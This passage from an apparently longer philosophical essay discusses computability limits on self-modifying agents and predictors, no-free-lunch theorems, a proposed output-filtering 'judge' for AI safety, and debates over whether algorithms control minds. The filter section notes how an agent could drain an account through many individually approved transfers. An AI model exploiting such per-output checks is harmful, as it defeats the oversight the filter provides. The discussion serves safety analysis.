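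Now let *f* be the agent's original program and *x* everything it has received from outside, including downloaded code. If the program has 20,000 bits and the agent has received a million bits, the complexity of any output is at most 1,020,000 bits plus *c*. Each download can raise this limit by no more than the information it contains. The limit stays fixed for Cockshott and Michaelson's computer, which receives no input.

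Self-modification without input therefore adds almost nothing by this measure. If an agent rewrites itself for a thousand years at 10¹⁸ steps a second, its first program and the number of steps determine the final contents of its memory. Writing down the number of steps takes about 100 bits.

But this bound limits information, which is different from ability. A file of the first trillion digits of π has very low complexity because a short program can calculate them, yet downloading it could save an agent a lot of work. The same is true of a fast chess program, if a slow search would eventually find the same moves. An agent may also gain a lot from rewriting itself to run faster, even though the same bound still applies to its outputs.

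### Why powerful predictors are complex

Shane Legg used Kolmogorov complexity to show that a simple program cannot learn to predict every sequence up to a high level of complexity. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006), a predictor is a program that reads the beginning of an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and always halts with a guess at the next digit. It learns a sequence if all its guesses are right from some point on. The paper sets no limit on its time or memory.

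For every predictor there is a computable sequence that it gets wrong at every step, because each digit can be chosen to be the opposite of the predictor's guess. For example, suppose a predictor guesses 0 first and then always repeats the previous digit. Its first guess is 0, so the sequence begins with 1. It then guesses 1, so the next digit is 0, and so on. The predictor gets every digit of the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, … wrong, even though the pattern is simple enough for most children to spot.

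The program for the defeating sequence consists of the predictor and an instruction to reverse its guesses. The sequence is therefore at most slightly more complex than the predictor. If a predictor *p* learns every sequence with a complexity of up to *n* bits, the sequence that defeats it must have a complexity above *n*, so

*K*(*p*) > *n* − *c*

for some constant *c*. Individual sequences can be much more complex than a predictor that learns them. The program that always guesses 0 learns every sequence that ends in 0s for ever, however complicated the beginning is. The theorem rules out a simple predictor that learns *all* sequences up to a high complexity.

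Legg also proved that the bound is nearly exact, because a predictor with a complexity of only about *n* + 2 log₂ *n* can learn all these sequences. It contains *h*, the number of programs of up to *n* bits that print digits for ever. To predict the next digit, it runs all programs of up to *n* bits side by side until *h* of them have printed enough digits, then picks one whose output matches the sequence so far and gives that program's next digit. Once the sequence is long enough, only the *h* endless programs can have printed that many digits. For *n* = 1,000, *h* takes up roughly 1,020 bits. No algorithm can compute *h* for every *n*, so *h* resembles the advice about the longest-running machine.

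The theorem applies to the program a predictor starts with, so it also covers a predictor that rewrites itself as it learns. Learning from the sequence doesn't make up for complexity the starting program lacks. Code from elsewhere could, but only if it supplies the missing complexity.

The theorem may matter less in practice than it seems to. Legg proved that only sequences that are extraordinarily slow to compute require complex predictors. One simple predictor learns every sequence for which some program prints the first *n* digits in fewer than 2ⁿ steps once *n* is large enough. It tries all programs of up to *n* bits, with a time limit for each. After 50 digits, a single guess could take about 5 × 10³⁰ steps, so this predictor is too slow to use. Legg notes that the theorem also holds for measures of complexity that take time into account, since reversing a guess takes almost no time.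 Any fast predictor therefore fails on some sequence that is about as easy to generate as its own guesses.

Legg extended the result to agents that learn from rewards, because they have to predict which actions will bring rewards. He also showed that for any consistent formal system there is some *m* such that, for every *n* above *m*, nobody can use the system to prove that a particular predictor learns all sequences of complexity up to *n*. Otherwise a short program could search through the proofs until it found such a predictor and print it, although the predictor is too complex for a short program to print. Such predictors do exist, and someone might build one without being able to prove what it can do. Legg thought *m* would be around 1,000 for reasonable choices of system and universal machine.

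A more recent result concerns explanations. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate, as precisely as one likes, how likely the AI system is to give each output for each input. They prove that, apart from small terms,

surprise + length of explanation ≥ complexity of the right outputs

where surprise is the average number of bits by which the system fails to predict the right output, and the complexity is the average Kolmogorov complexity of that output when the input is already known. If the right outputs have an average complexity of a million bits and the surprise is 200,000, a completely faithful explanation needs about 800,000 bits, or 100,000 characters of ordinary text.

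The system's own program is a completely faithful explanation, but it may be far too long for anyone to understand. Suzuki and Wang conclude that people should settle for explaining the parts of a system's behaviour that matter to them. Their bound can't be much greater than the length of the outputs, so it is a bigger obstacle for systems that produce images or long documents than for those that give short answers.

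### Averaging over all environments

Legg's theorem leaves open whether some agents are better than others on average. Under one way of averaging, all agents do equally well. Such results are called "no free lunch" theorems, after a 1997 theorem by David Wolpert and William Macready about methods that search for the best option. Hibbard proved a version for agents.

In Hibbard's model, an environment is a table that gives the next state, an observation and a reward for each combination of state and action. The result depends on three assumptions:

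- The number of states lies between fixed limits.
- All permitted environments with the same number of states have equal weight.
- An environment never returns to an earlier state during the period that counts towards the score.

Every agent then has the same average score, which is the average of the possible rewards. If the only rewards are 0 and 1, a brilliant learner and an agent that acts at random both average 1/2.

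The proof pairs up environments. If going left in a certain state brings a reward of 1 in one environment, the collection includes another that is identical except that going left in that state brings 0. The agent has never been in that state before, so it has observed the same things in both environments and acts the same way. Every reward has such a counterpart, so all rewards are equally common on average, whatever the agent does. Even if going left has brought a reward of 1 a hundred times, it will do so next time in only half of the environments that match what the agent has observed.

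Hibbard thinks that the real universe never returns to the same state, because of the second law of thermodynamics, but that people can predict events because new situations resemble old ones. Giving all tables equal weight removes that resemblance. The theorem is a good reason to doubt that any agent, self-modifying or otherwise, could be better than the rest at everything, but it leaves open whether one agent could be much better than another in a world with regularities.

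The universal intelligence score avoids this result by giving more weight to simple environments, but the weights depend heavily on the choice of universal machine. Hibbard shows that for any environment, some universal machine gives that environment half of the possible weight and the others almost none. With a universal machine that favoured chess this way, Deep Blue would outscore the crude learner that Legg and Hutter ranked above it.

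### Building agents from proved parts

Rice's theorem applies to arbitrary programs, but designers can choose which programs to write. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes building AI systems only from components proved to halt and to meet their specification, combined in ways that preserve both properties. This gives an infinite family of systems that all meet the specification, so nobody has to inspect an arbitrary program.

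They express the specification as a judge, a program that takes an input and an output and either accepts or rejects the output. Their simplest construction is a filter:

1. Run the AI model on the input until it halts.
2. Run the judge on the model's output.
3. If the judge accepts the output, pass it on. Otherwise replace it with a fallback that the judge accepts.

Every output of the combined system satisfies the judge, however badly the model behaves. The proof assumes only that the model and the judge always halt and that every input has an acceptable fallback. An ordinary neural network always halts because it performs a fixed number of operations, such as additions and multiplications.

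Putting such a model in a loop can remove the guarantee. An AI agent may call a language model repeatedly until the model's output indicates that the task is finished, which might never happen. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a fixed number of steps, or a utility function in which the penalty for elapsed time eventually outweighs any reward. The counter stops the agent whatever it is trying to do, but the utility function works only if the agent maximises it, which is the kind of property that nobody can check for an arbitrary program.

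They also say that guaranteed halting makes other properties decidable, including whether the system satisfies its judge. This holds only if the size of the inputs is limited. If every input has *L* bits, there are 2ᴸ possible inputs, so one can in principle run the system on each and check the output. If inputs can be of any length, there is no general test, by Rice's result about programs that always halt. The filter doesn't need such a test because it checks each output as it arrives. It can therefore also work in a system that never halts, such as a booking service, as long as the system finishes computing each reply.

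*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI* (2026) is more pessimistic, arguing from the theorems of Gödel and Turing that any sufficiently expressive AI system will show undecidable and unpredictable behaviour. This claim is compatible with the filter. Suppose a system runs any program it receives for up to a million steps and then filters the result. Running the system may be the quickest way to find out what it will output, but one can prove in advance that the judge will accept the output.

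The guarantee is only useful if the judge is well defined, and Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining it is the main practical difficulty. They also point out that the same method could produce a system that provably misbehaves. A system that always gives the fallback satisfies the judge even if it never does anything useful. A judge that looks at one output at a time may also miss the outputs' combined effect. If it accepts any bank transfer of up to $50, an agent can empty an account with a hundred transfers while the proof that every output satisfies the judge remains correct.

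## Could it be empty or false to say that an algorithm controls a mind?

The limits on what programs can do apply to a person only if an algorithm controls that person. A laptop has a stored program that its owner can read and replace, but nobody has found such a program in a brain. Some philosophers consider it empty to say that an algorithm controls a mind, because they think people can find an algorithm in anything, even a rock. Others consider it false, because they think minds do things that no algorithm can.

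### Orbits and programs

An astronomer can predict where a planet will be with a very short program. It stores the planet's position *x* and velocity *v*, works out the acceleration *g*(*x*) that the sun's gravity causes there, and moves ahead by a small amount of time *d*:

new *v* = *v* + *g*(*x*) · *d*

new *x* = *x* + new *v* · *d*

The program then repeats these two lines. The program describes the orbit, but the planet doesn't store *x* or look up a formula. If the astronomer changes a line, the predictions change but the orbit doesn't. If someone changes a line of the program in a chess computer's memory, the computer plays different moves. To control a system, an algorithm has to help cause the system's behavior, not just match it as a description does.

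The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* makes the same distinction for rocks, rivers and ecosystems, which scientists can model on computers without supposing that the things themselves compute. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), the philosopher John Searle notes that a word processor simulates a typewriter better than any program of the time simulated a brain, yet nobody concludes that typewriters work by running word-processing software. Searle accepts that a computer could simulate a brain, and denies only that the simulation would explain how the brain works.

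Searle's standard for following an algorithm is very strict. Someone doing long division consciously follows the rules, and this explains what they write down. A pocket calculator, according to Searle, only behaves as if it were following them. By that standard, no algorithm controls a desktop computer either, and most critics of the LessWrong description would not want to claim that. Searle admits that people explain what a key does by saying which text editor the machine is running, but he thinks such explanations rely on the programmer's intentions. The explanations don't seem to need those intentions, since switching editors changes what the key does even if everyone has forgotten who wrote them.

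Swapping programs is a simple test of control, but it works only if someone can remove the program. A machine with its rule table built into its wiring has no removable program, and if a brain follows an algorithm, it is presumably more like that machine. To say that such a system follows an algorithm, we need an account of implementation, the relation between a physical system and a computation it carries out.

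### Putnam's rock

On the simplest account, a system implements a computation if its physical states can be paired with the computation's states so that the two change in step. This account goes back to Hilary Putnam, who argued in the 1960s that a mind is something like a program. In an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, he argued that every ordinary open system, meaning one exposed to outside influences, implements every finite automaton that takes no input.

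Take an automaton with two states, A and B, that always switches from one to the other. Over seven steps it goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A. Putnam's argument that a rock implements it goes roughly as follows:

1. Choose any period of seven minutes and divide it into single minutes.
2. The rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep changing it slightly.
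3. Group together all the total states that the rock goes through in the first minute and call the group *s*₁. Do the same for the other minutes. By step 2, no two groups overlap.
4. Let the rock count as being in state *a* whenever it is in *s*₁, *s*₃, *s*₅ or *s*₇, and in state *b* whenever it is in *s*₂, *s*₄ or *s*₆.
5. Pair *a* with A and *b* with B. The rock goes through *a*, *b*, *a*, *b*, *a*, *b*, *a*, just as the automaton requires.
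6. The laws of nature, together with conditions around the rock, determine each change, so being in *a* causes the rock to go into *b*, and the other way round.

If the rock is warming steadily in the sun, its temperature alone is enough to tell the minutes apart:

| Minute | Temperature of the rock | Group | Rock's state | Automaton's state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 to 20.1 °C | *s*₁ | *a* | A |
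| 2 | 20.1 to 20.2 °C | *s*₂ | *b* | B |
| 3 | 20.2 to 20.3 °C | *s*₃ | *a* | A |
| 4 | 20.3 to 20.4 °C | *s*₄ | *b* | B |

The same method works for an automaton with a million states, given enough intervals. If having a mind means implementing the right automaton, and that automaton takes no input, then the rock has a mind.

Putnam limited this result to automata without inputs and outputs, since a rock can't play chess however we label its states. But he argued that any system with the same inputs and outputs as an automaton implements that automaton. If so, the minimax player and the table player at tic-tac-toe would implement each other's algorithms, and saying that a particular algorithm controls an agent would describe only the agent's behavior.

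Searle reached a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. He wrote that the wall behind him is running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of moving molecules in it has the same structure as the program. He added that a big enough wall would also be running any program that a brain runs.

Searle thinks a tighter definition of computation could block this result, but a deeper problem would remain. A voltage is a 0 or a 1 only because people assign it that role, not because of anything in physics. Similarly, people make an object function as a chair by sitting on it. Searle therefore considers the claim that the brain is a digital computer too unclear even to be false.

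### Transitions that never happened

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replies that Putnam has matched the rock to only one run of the automaton. Implementing the automaton also requires that if the system were in any state paired with A, it would go into a state paired with B, however it had got there. The rock fails this requirement because, if a cloud had covered the sun in the second minute, the rock might have cooled and never entered *s*₃. Putnam's sixth step holds only if we are told what the surroundings will be like during the next minute, and Chalmers objects that this assumes much of what the state was supposed to determine.

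The rock also has no states that correspond to those the automaton didn't enter. Suppose the automaton has two more states, C and D, and switches between them if it starts in either. A run that begins in A never reaches them, so Putnam's recipe pairs them with nothing in the rock, although they are as much a part of the automaton as A and B.

Having made these objections, Chalmers shows how to get round them. Give the rock a clock, meaning some part that reliably goes through a series of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, meaning some part that stays wherever it is put. Then pair the combined states with the automaton's:

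| | Clock at 1 | Clock at 2 | Clock at 3 | Clock at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial at 1 | A | B | A | B |
| Dial at 2 | C | D | C | D |

If the dial had been at 2, the system would have gone through C, D, C and D, so it now makes the right transitions even for states that never came up. The clock must never run out of new states, or the last column would have no successor. Many ordinary objects contain something that could serve as a clock and a dial, so Putnam's conclusion about automata without input still holds almost unchanged.

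Chalmers takes this to show that automata without input are too simple to describe a mind. Each one goes through a single sequence of states until it enters a loop. A videotape of someone's life also goes through a fixed series of states, but it can't respond to anything, while the person would have acted differently if different things had happened.

Adding inputs helps less than one might expect. Imagine a machine that replies 0 to every number, and another that tests each number for primality and then replies 0 regardless. Now give the first machine a dial and have it keep a list of every input it receives. For each possible list, we can work out what state the prime tester would be in after those inputs, and pair the list with that state. This pairing gets every transition right, including those for inputs that never arrived, so the first machine implements the second, even though it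 only keeps a list and whoever drew up the pairing did the primality testing.

To exclude such cases, Chalmers requires the states to have parts. In what he calls a combinatorial state automaton, each state is a combination of values, and each value must correspond to a separate region of the physical system. The transitions must be right for every combination. In the toy machine with memory cells A, B and C, for example, when it is A's turn and the cells hold 1, 3 and 2, the number in C becomes 3. If A had held 2 instead, with the other cells unchanged, the number in C would have become 4. To implement this machine, a rock would need a separate region for each cell, and changing the first region alone would have to produce the corresponding change in what happened next in the third. Hardly any rocks would meet these requirements, and each added cell would make it less likely that a rock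 did.

That suggests a way to test whether a brain implements a proposed algorithm. Researchers would have to specify which parts of the brain correspond to which parts of the algorithm, stimulate or silence some of those brain parts to produce combinations of states that don't normally occur, and check whether the brain then enters the states the algorithm requires. The claim that an algorithm controls the brain would not be empty if that algorithm passed many such tests and its rivals failed, but Putnam would be right if every proposed algorithm passed equally well.

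### What Chalmers's reply leaves unsettled

Chalmers points out that his own account still admits some false implementations. In these, every part records the previous contents of every part, and someone pairs the records with the right values afterwards. Such a system with three parts triples in size at each step. After 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size, so nobody will ever encounter one, but a good definition should exclude it for a better reason than its size. Chalmers suggests requiring a single uniform mechanism behind each transition, but he doesn't work out what "uniform" would mean.

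The account may also be too strict in requiring separate regions. Many computers use virtual memory, which moves data around to wherever there is free space. A value in the program then has no region of its own, although the computer is surely running the program. But if we drop the requirement altogether, the parts lose their independence and the earlier trick with lists works again, so we need a requirement somewhere in between.

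Even a perfect definition might pick out more than one algorithm. Shagrir (2012), in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, argues that theories like this one still allow one physical system to implement several different complex automata at once. Chalmers accepts this for a computer running two programs, and would expect two minds if each program were sufficient for a mind. Having several algorithms in one system is a problem for anyone who speaks of *the* algorithm that controls a mind, as is the difficulty of saying when two programs are the same algorithm.

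Searle's point about 0s and 1s is also right in a limited way. Suppose an electronic gate puts out 7 volts if both of its inputs are at 7 volts, and 4 volts otherwise. If 7 volts means 1, the gate puts out 1 only when both inputs are 1, making it an AND gate. If 4 volts means 1, it puts out 1 when at least one input is 1, making it an OR gate. Nothing in the gate favours either name. But both descriptions agree on which voltages follow which, and those relations control what happens next. Chalmers's definition concerns only these relations, so whether a system meets it can be a matter of fact even if the labels are a matter of choice.

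More recent accounts try to distinguish computers more firmly from everything else. In his 2026 review of *The Physical Signature of Computation*, Luke Kersten asks what separates a laptop and a brain from a bucket of water and a solar system, and remarks that the obvious answer is harder to justify than one might expect. The book, by Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini, adds the condition that knowing the exact physical state should tell us neither more nor less about the rest of the computation than knowing the computational state does. The warming rock fails this condition because a temperature of 20.25 °C tells us that the rock is in its third minute, while the computational state "A" could mean the first, third, fifth or seventh.

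In *Who's afraid of unlimited pancomputationalism?*, a discussion of the book, Andre Curtis-Trudel questions whether we need such a line. The same stack of cardboard is one deck and 52 cards, and we could divide it to get nearly any other number, but this doesn't make counting trivial. Someone who asks how many cards there are wants to hear 52. Likewise, a scientist may have good reasons to prefer one computational description, even if countless others are true. Anderson and Piccinini reply that a count of cards reflects how the stack really divides into parts, whereas Putnam's pairing reflects nothing about the rock's structure.

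Nobody in this exchange thinks Putnam's pairing is useful. But usefulness isn't quite enough to support the LessWrong description. The two-line program for the planet is very useful and controls nothing, so a defender of the description also needs a distinction like the one Anderson and Piccinini propose.

The Santa Fe Institute's *What does it mean to compute?* describes work by the physicists David Wolpert and Jan Korbel that explicitly maps abstract computing devices onto real systems that change over time. Korbel expects this mapping to show what a given system computes. If it applies to any such system, it presumably applies to planets, and we would still need to explain why a laptop's computation matters in a way that a planet's doesn't.

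Defining an algorithm as whatever pattern of causes a system has also leaves no room for mistakes. Most people would say that Intel's faulty Pentium got some divisions wrong, but under this definition it divided correctly by a slightly unusual method. Piccinini and others therefore define a computing system as a mechanism with the *function* of processing its inputs by certain rules, which it may fail to do. Engineers give a processor its function. It is less clear what gives a brain one, although evolution is the usual candidate.

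### The argument from Gödel's theorem

In 1961 the philosopher John Lucas argued that no algorithm could match the reasoning of a human mathematician, and the physicist Roger Penrose later argued the same. Both relied on a theorem Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules whose proofs a program can list, and it is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. Gödel showed that a consistent formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic can't prove its own consistency.

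One can put this in terms of halting. Write a program that goes through all the proofs in a system F and halts if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If F is consistent, the search never halts, and F can't prove that it never halts. In a slightly simplified form, the argument against algorithms is then:

1. Suppose some algorithm lists exactly the arithmetical statements that a certain ideal mathematician can establish. Call the resulting system F.
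2. The mathematician can establish that F is consistent.
3. The mathematician can therefore establish that the search for a contradiction in F never halts.
4. By the first step, F must prove this as well.
5. By Gödel's theorem, F can't prove it if F is consistent.
6. This is a contradiction, so no algorithm lists exactly what the mathematician can establish.

Nearly all the dispute is about the second step. A mathematician can easily prove that *if* F is consistent, the search never halts, but a machine can prove that too, as Putnam had pointed out in 1960 about a similar argument. The mathematician does better than the machine only by knowing that F is consistent, and F is supposed to contain all of the mathematician's reasoning about arithmetic.

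Probably nobody knows this. Gottlob Frege spent years building arithmetic on axioms that he took to be laws of logic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed that they led to a contradiction. People trust modern set theory partly because a century of work hasn't turned up a contradiction in it, and a program could collect that sort of evidence too. If the algorithm is millions of lines long, a mathematician could also read through it without recognising it as a description of their own thinking, and might then have no particular reason to believe it consistent. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf concluded in 1967 that we may well be machines, but if so, we can't find out which ones.

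Penrose replied that individual slips don't matter, because mathematicians can correct them, and that the argument should be about what they accept after careful checking. But the method of checking may also have flaws. Knowing that everything it will ever approve is consistent is at least as hard as knowing that ordinary reasoning is consistent.

Alan Turing had an answer long before Lucas wrote. In a 1947 lecture to the London Mathematical Society, he said that the theorems about the limits of machines apply to machines that never make mistakes, and that one can't expect a machine to be both infallible and intelligent. Human mathematicians publish errors and retract them, so it is fair to allow a machine to do the same. Gödel's theorem doesn't prevent a machine from announcing that the search for a contradiction in its own reasoning will never halt, if the machine sometimes announces things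 that it hasn't proved or that are false. The machine may even be right, though it has no proof, and quite possibly the mathematician has none either. Turing added in 1950 that a person might outdo one particular machine on such a question, but nobody could outdo all machines at once.

The argument must also assume an ideal mathematician with unlimited time. A real one establishes only finitely many statements in a lifetime, and a program could list them. Likewise, a huge table could match everything a person does in a lifetime, as it could for any agent with finitely many possible percepts. So nobody can show that no algorithm fits a finite record of what people say and do. Critics of the LessWrong description would do better to argue that such a table doesn't control anyone, which few people would dispute.

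Gödel drew a more careful conclusion. In 1951 he said that either the human mind goes beyond every finite machine, or there are problems about whole numbers that no human mind can ever solve. He hoped the first was true, but his theorem leaves both possibilities open.

Lucas and Penrose would have a stronger case if people had a method that reliably settled consistency questions of any difficulty, with no sign of the limits that programs run into. We have no such method at present. Rapaport (2022), in *Will AI Succeed?*, holds that only a logical or mathematical argument could show that some part of thinking is uncomputable, and notes that no such argument is as generally accepted as the halting theorem. This is a fair summary of where the Gödelian argument stands. But the lack of an accepted argument gives us no positive reason to think that an algorithm is behind our thinking, and Rapaport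 says only that intelligence is probably computable.

### Picking out what matters

A newer argument is about living things in general, including bacteria, rather than mathematicians. *Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024) argues that living things can work out what is relevant, and that no set of rules can do this for them. It develops an argument that Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman published in 2022.

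The argument starts from the statistician Leonard Savage's distinction between small and large worlds. Chess is a small world because the pieces, the legal moves and what counts as winning are fixed before the game starts, so a program can search for a good move. An animal lives in a large world, where cues are scarce or misleading and nobody has listed the possible moves. Kauffman illustrates this with the uses of a screwdriver. It can turn a screw, open a tin of paint or wedge a door, and there seems to be no complete list, because the next use depends on what else is around and what someone wants.

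An agent can't search for a solution until it has settled what the problem is. It needs a goal, a set of possible actions and some idea of which features of its surroundings matter. Rules of thumb can cut down the search, but the agent must first recognize that a given rule suits the situation. Jaeger and colleagues argue that a further algorithm can't select the relevant features, because that would be a new search problem with its own set of possibilities, which would have to be narrowed down in turn, and so on without end. They also argue that relevant things have no property in common that a rule could look for. Since organisms do pick out what matters, they conclude that organisms don't do it by algorithm.

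Jaeger and colleagues' own explanation is that organisms have something at stake. A cell must keep making its own parts or it dies. Things are good or bad for it depending on whether they help it survive, so some features of the world matter to it before it has calculated anything. Programs have only the purposes people give them. Jaeger and colleagues allow that an algorithm can simulate parts of what an organism does, but deny that it can capture all of it.

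The regress is endless if every selection requires an earlier one, but not every system selects that way. A thermostat's sensor responds only to heat, so the thermostat needn't judge the colour of the wallpaper irrelevant before ignoring it. Many bacteria swim on for longer when the sugar concentration around them is rising, and they needn't consider everything else to do so. The regress ends once some part of the agent simply responds to certain things and not others, which a fixed rule can do as well as a cell can. Evolution presumably set up these responses in cells, and a designer or training process sets them up in programs.

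An open-ended world also doesn't by itself require an open-ended set of rules. A processor's fixed rule U allows any change of program that fits in memory, and a fixed rule at the lowest level is likewise compatible with new categories and new ways of framing a problem at higher levels. Jaeger and colleagues would answer that these are still only arrangements of symbols inside a frame that somebody laid down in advance. That may be so, but a cell also works within a frame fixed in advance, the laws of chemistry.

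They also appeal to Gödel, arguing that if we can't completely formalise arithmetic, we shouldn't expect to formalise the world. But an agent can act without a complete theory of its surroundings. A chess program can play superbly without proving every truth about chess, and a program that acts on guesses can still act when F leaves some statements unproved.

The remaining claim, about stakes, is harder to dismiss. A thermostat has nothing to lose if the room gets cold. If having a goal means having something to lose, as Jaeger and colleagues think, a program in a data centre may have no goals of its own, whatever it achieves. But this is a claim about what a goal is, and it doesn't rule out control by an algorithm. A robot that had to find its own energy and repair its own parts would have something to lose, and an algorithm might still determine each of its actions. Bruiger (2021), in *What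 Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, takes a similar view of organisms and accepts that a robot might conceivably maintain itself and have its own goals, though it would differ from a creature whose individual cells do the same.

Few replies have been published. A blog review of *Naturalizing relevance realization* objects that the argument rests on classical notions of computation and leaves out unconventional ways of processing information, which might solve the problem of relevance within a computational account. Such processing could still be called computation, but perhaps not an algorithm if no Turing machine can simulate it. *Scaling Relevance Realization from Life to Mind*, a later paper that builds on the argument, draws implications for "enactive AI", so some people who favour the approach evidently don't think it rules out artificial agents.

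Much depends on what a simulation leaves out. A simulated hurricane doesn't blow anything over, but Rapaport points out that a program that composes in the style of Bach is really writing music. Choosing an action seems more like composing music than like blowing things over. If a program in a robot body always chose as a living animal would, even in situations new to both, it is hard to see what part of picking out the relevant features it would have failed to do. Someone who thinks an algorithm can only simulate this ability might answer that the robot had only copied the results. That would make their claim one about how organisms work, and it wouldn't rule out an algorithm that controls an equally capable agent of another kind.

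Experiments could provide evidence about whether fixed rules can pick out what matters. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 neurons, and a simulation could in principle be built entirely from measurements of its cells. If the simulated worm coped as well as real worms do with new surroundings that its builders had not planned for, that would be strong evidence that fixed rules can pick out what matters. If such simulations kept failing, mostly in unfamiliar situations, even though every simulated cell behaved correctly on its own, Jaeger and colleagues would have a much stronger case than they have now. A successful simulation still wouldn't show that the living worm follows an algorithm, just as the astronomer's program doesn't show that a planet does. To find that out, someone would have to alter the worm's own cells one at a time and check what the cells did next.
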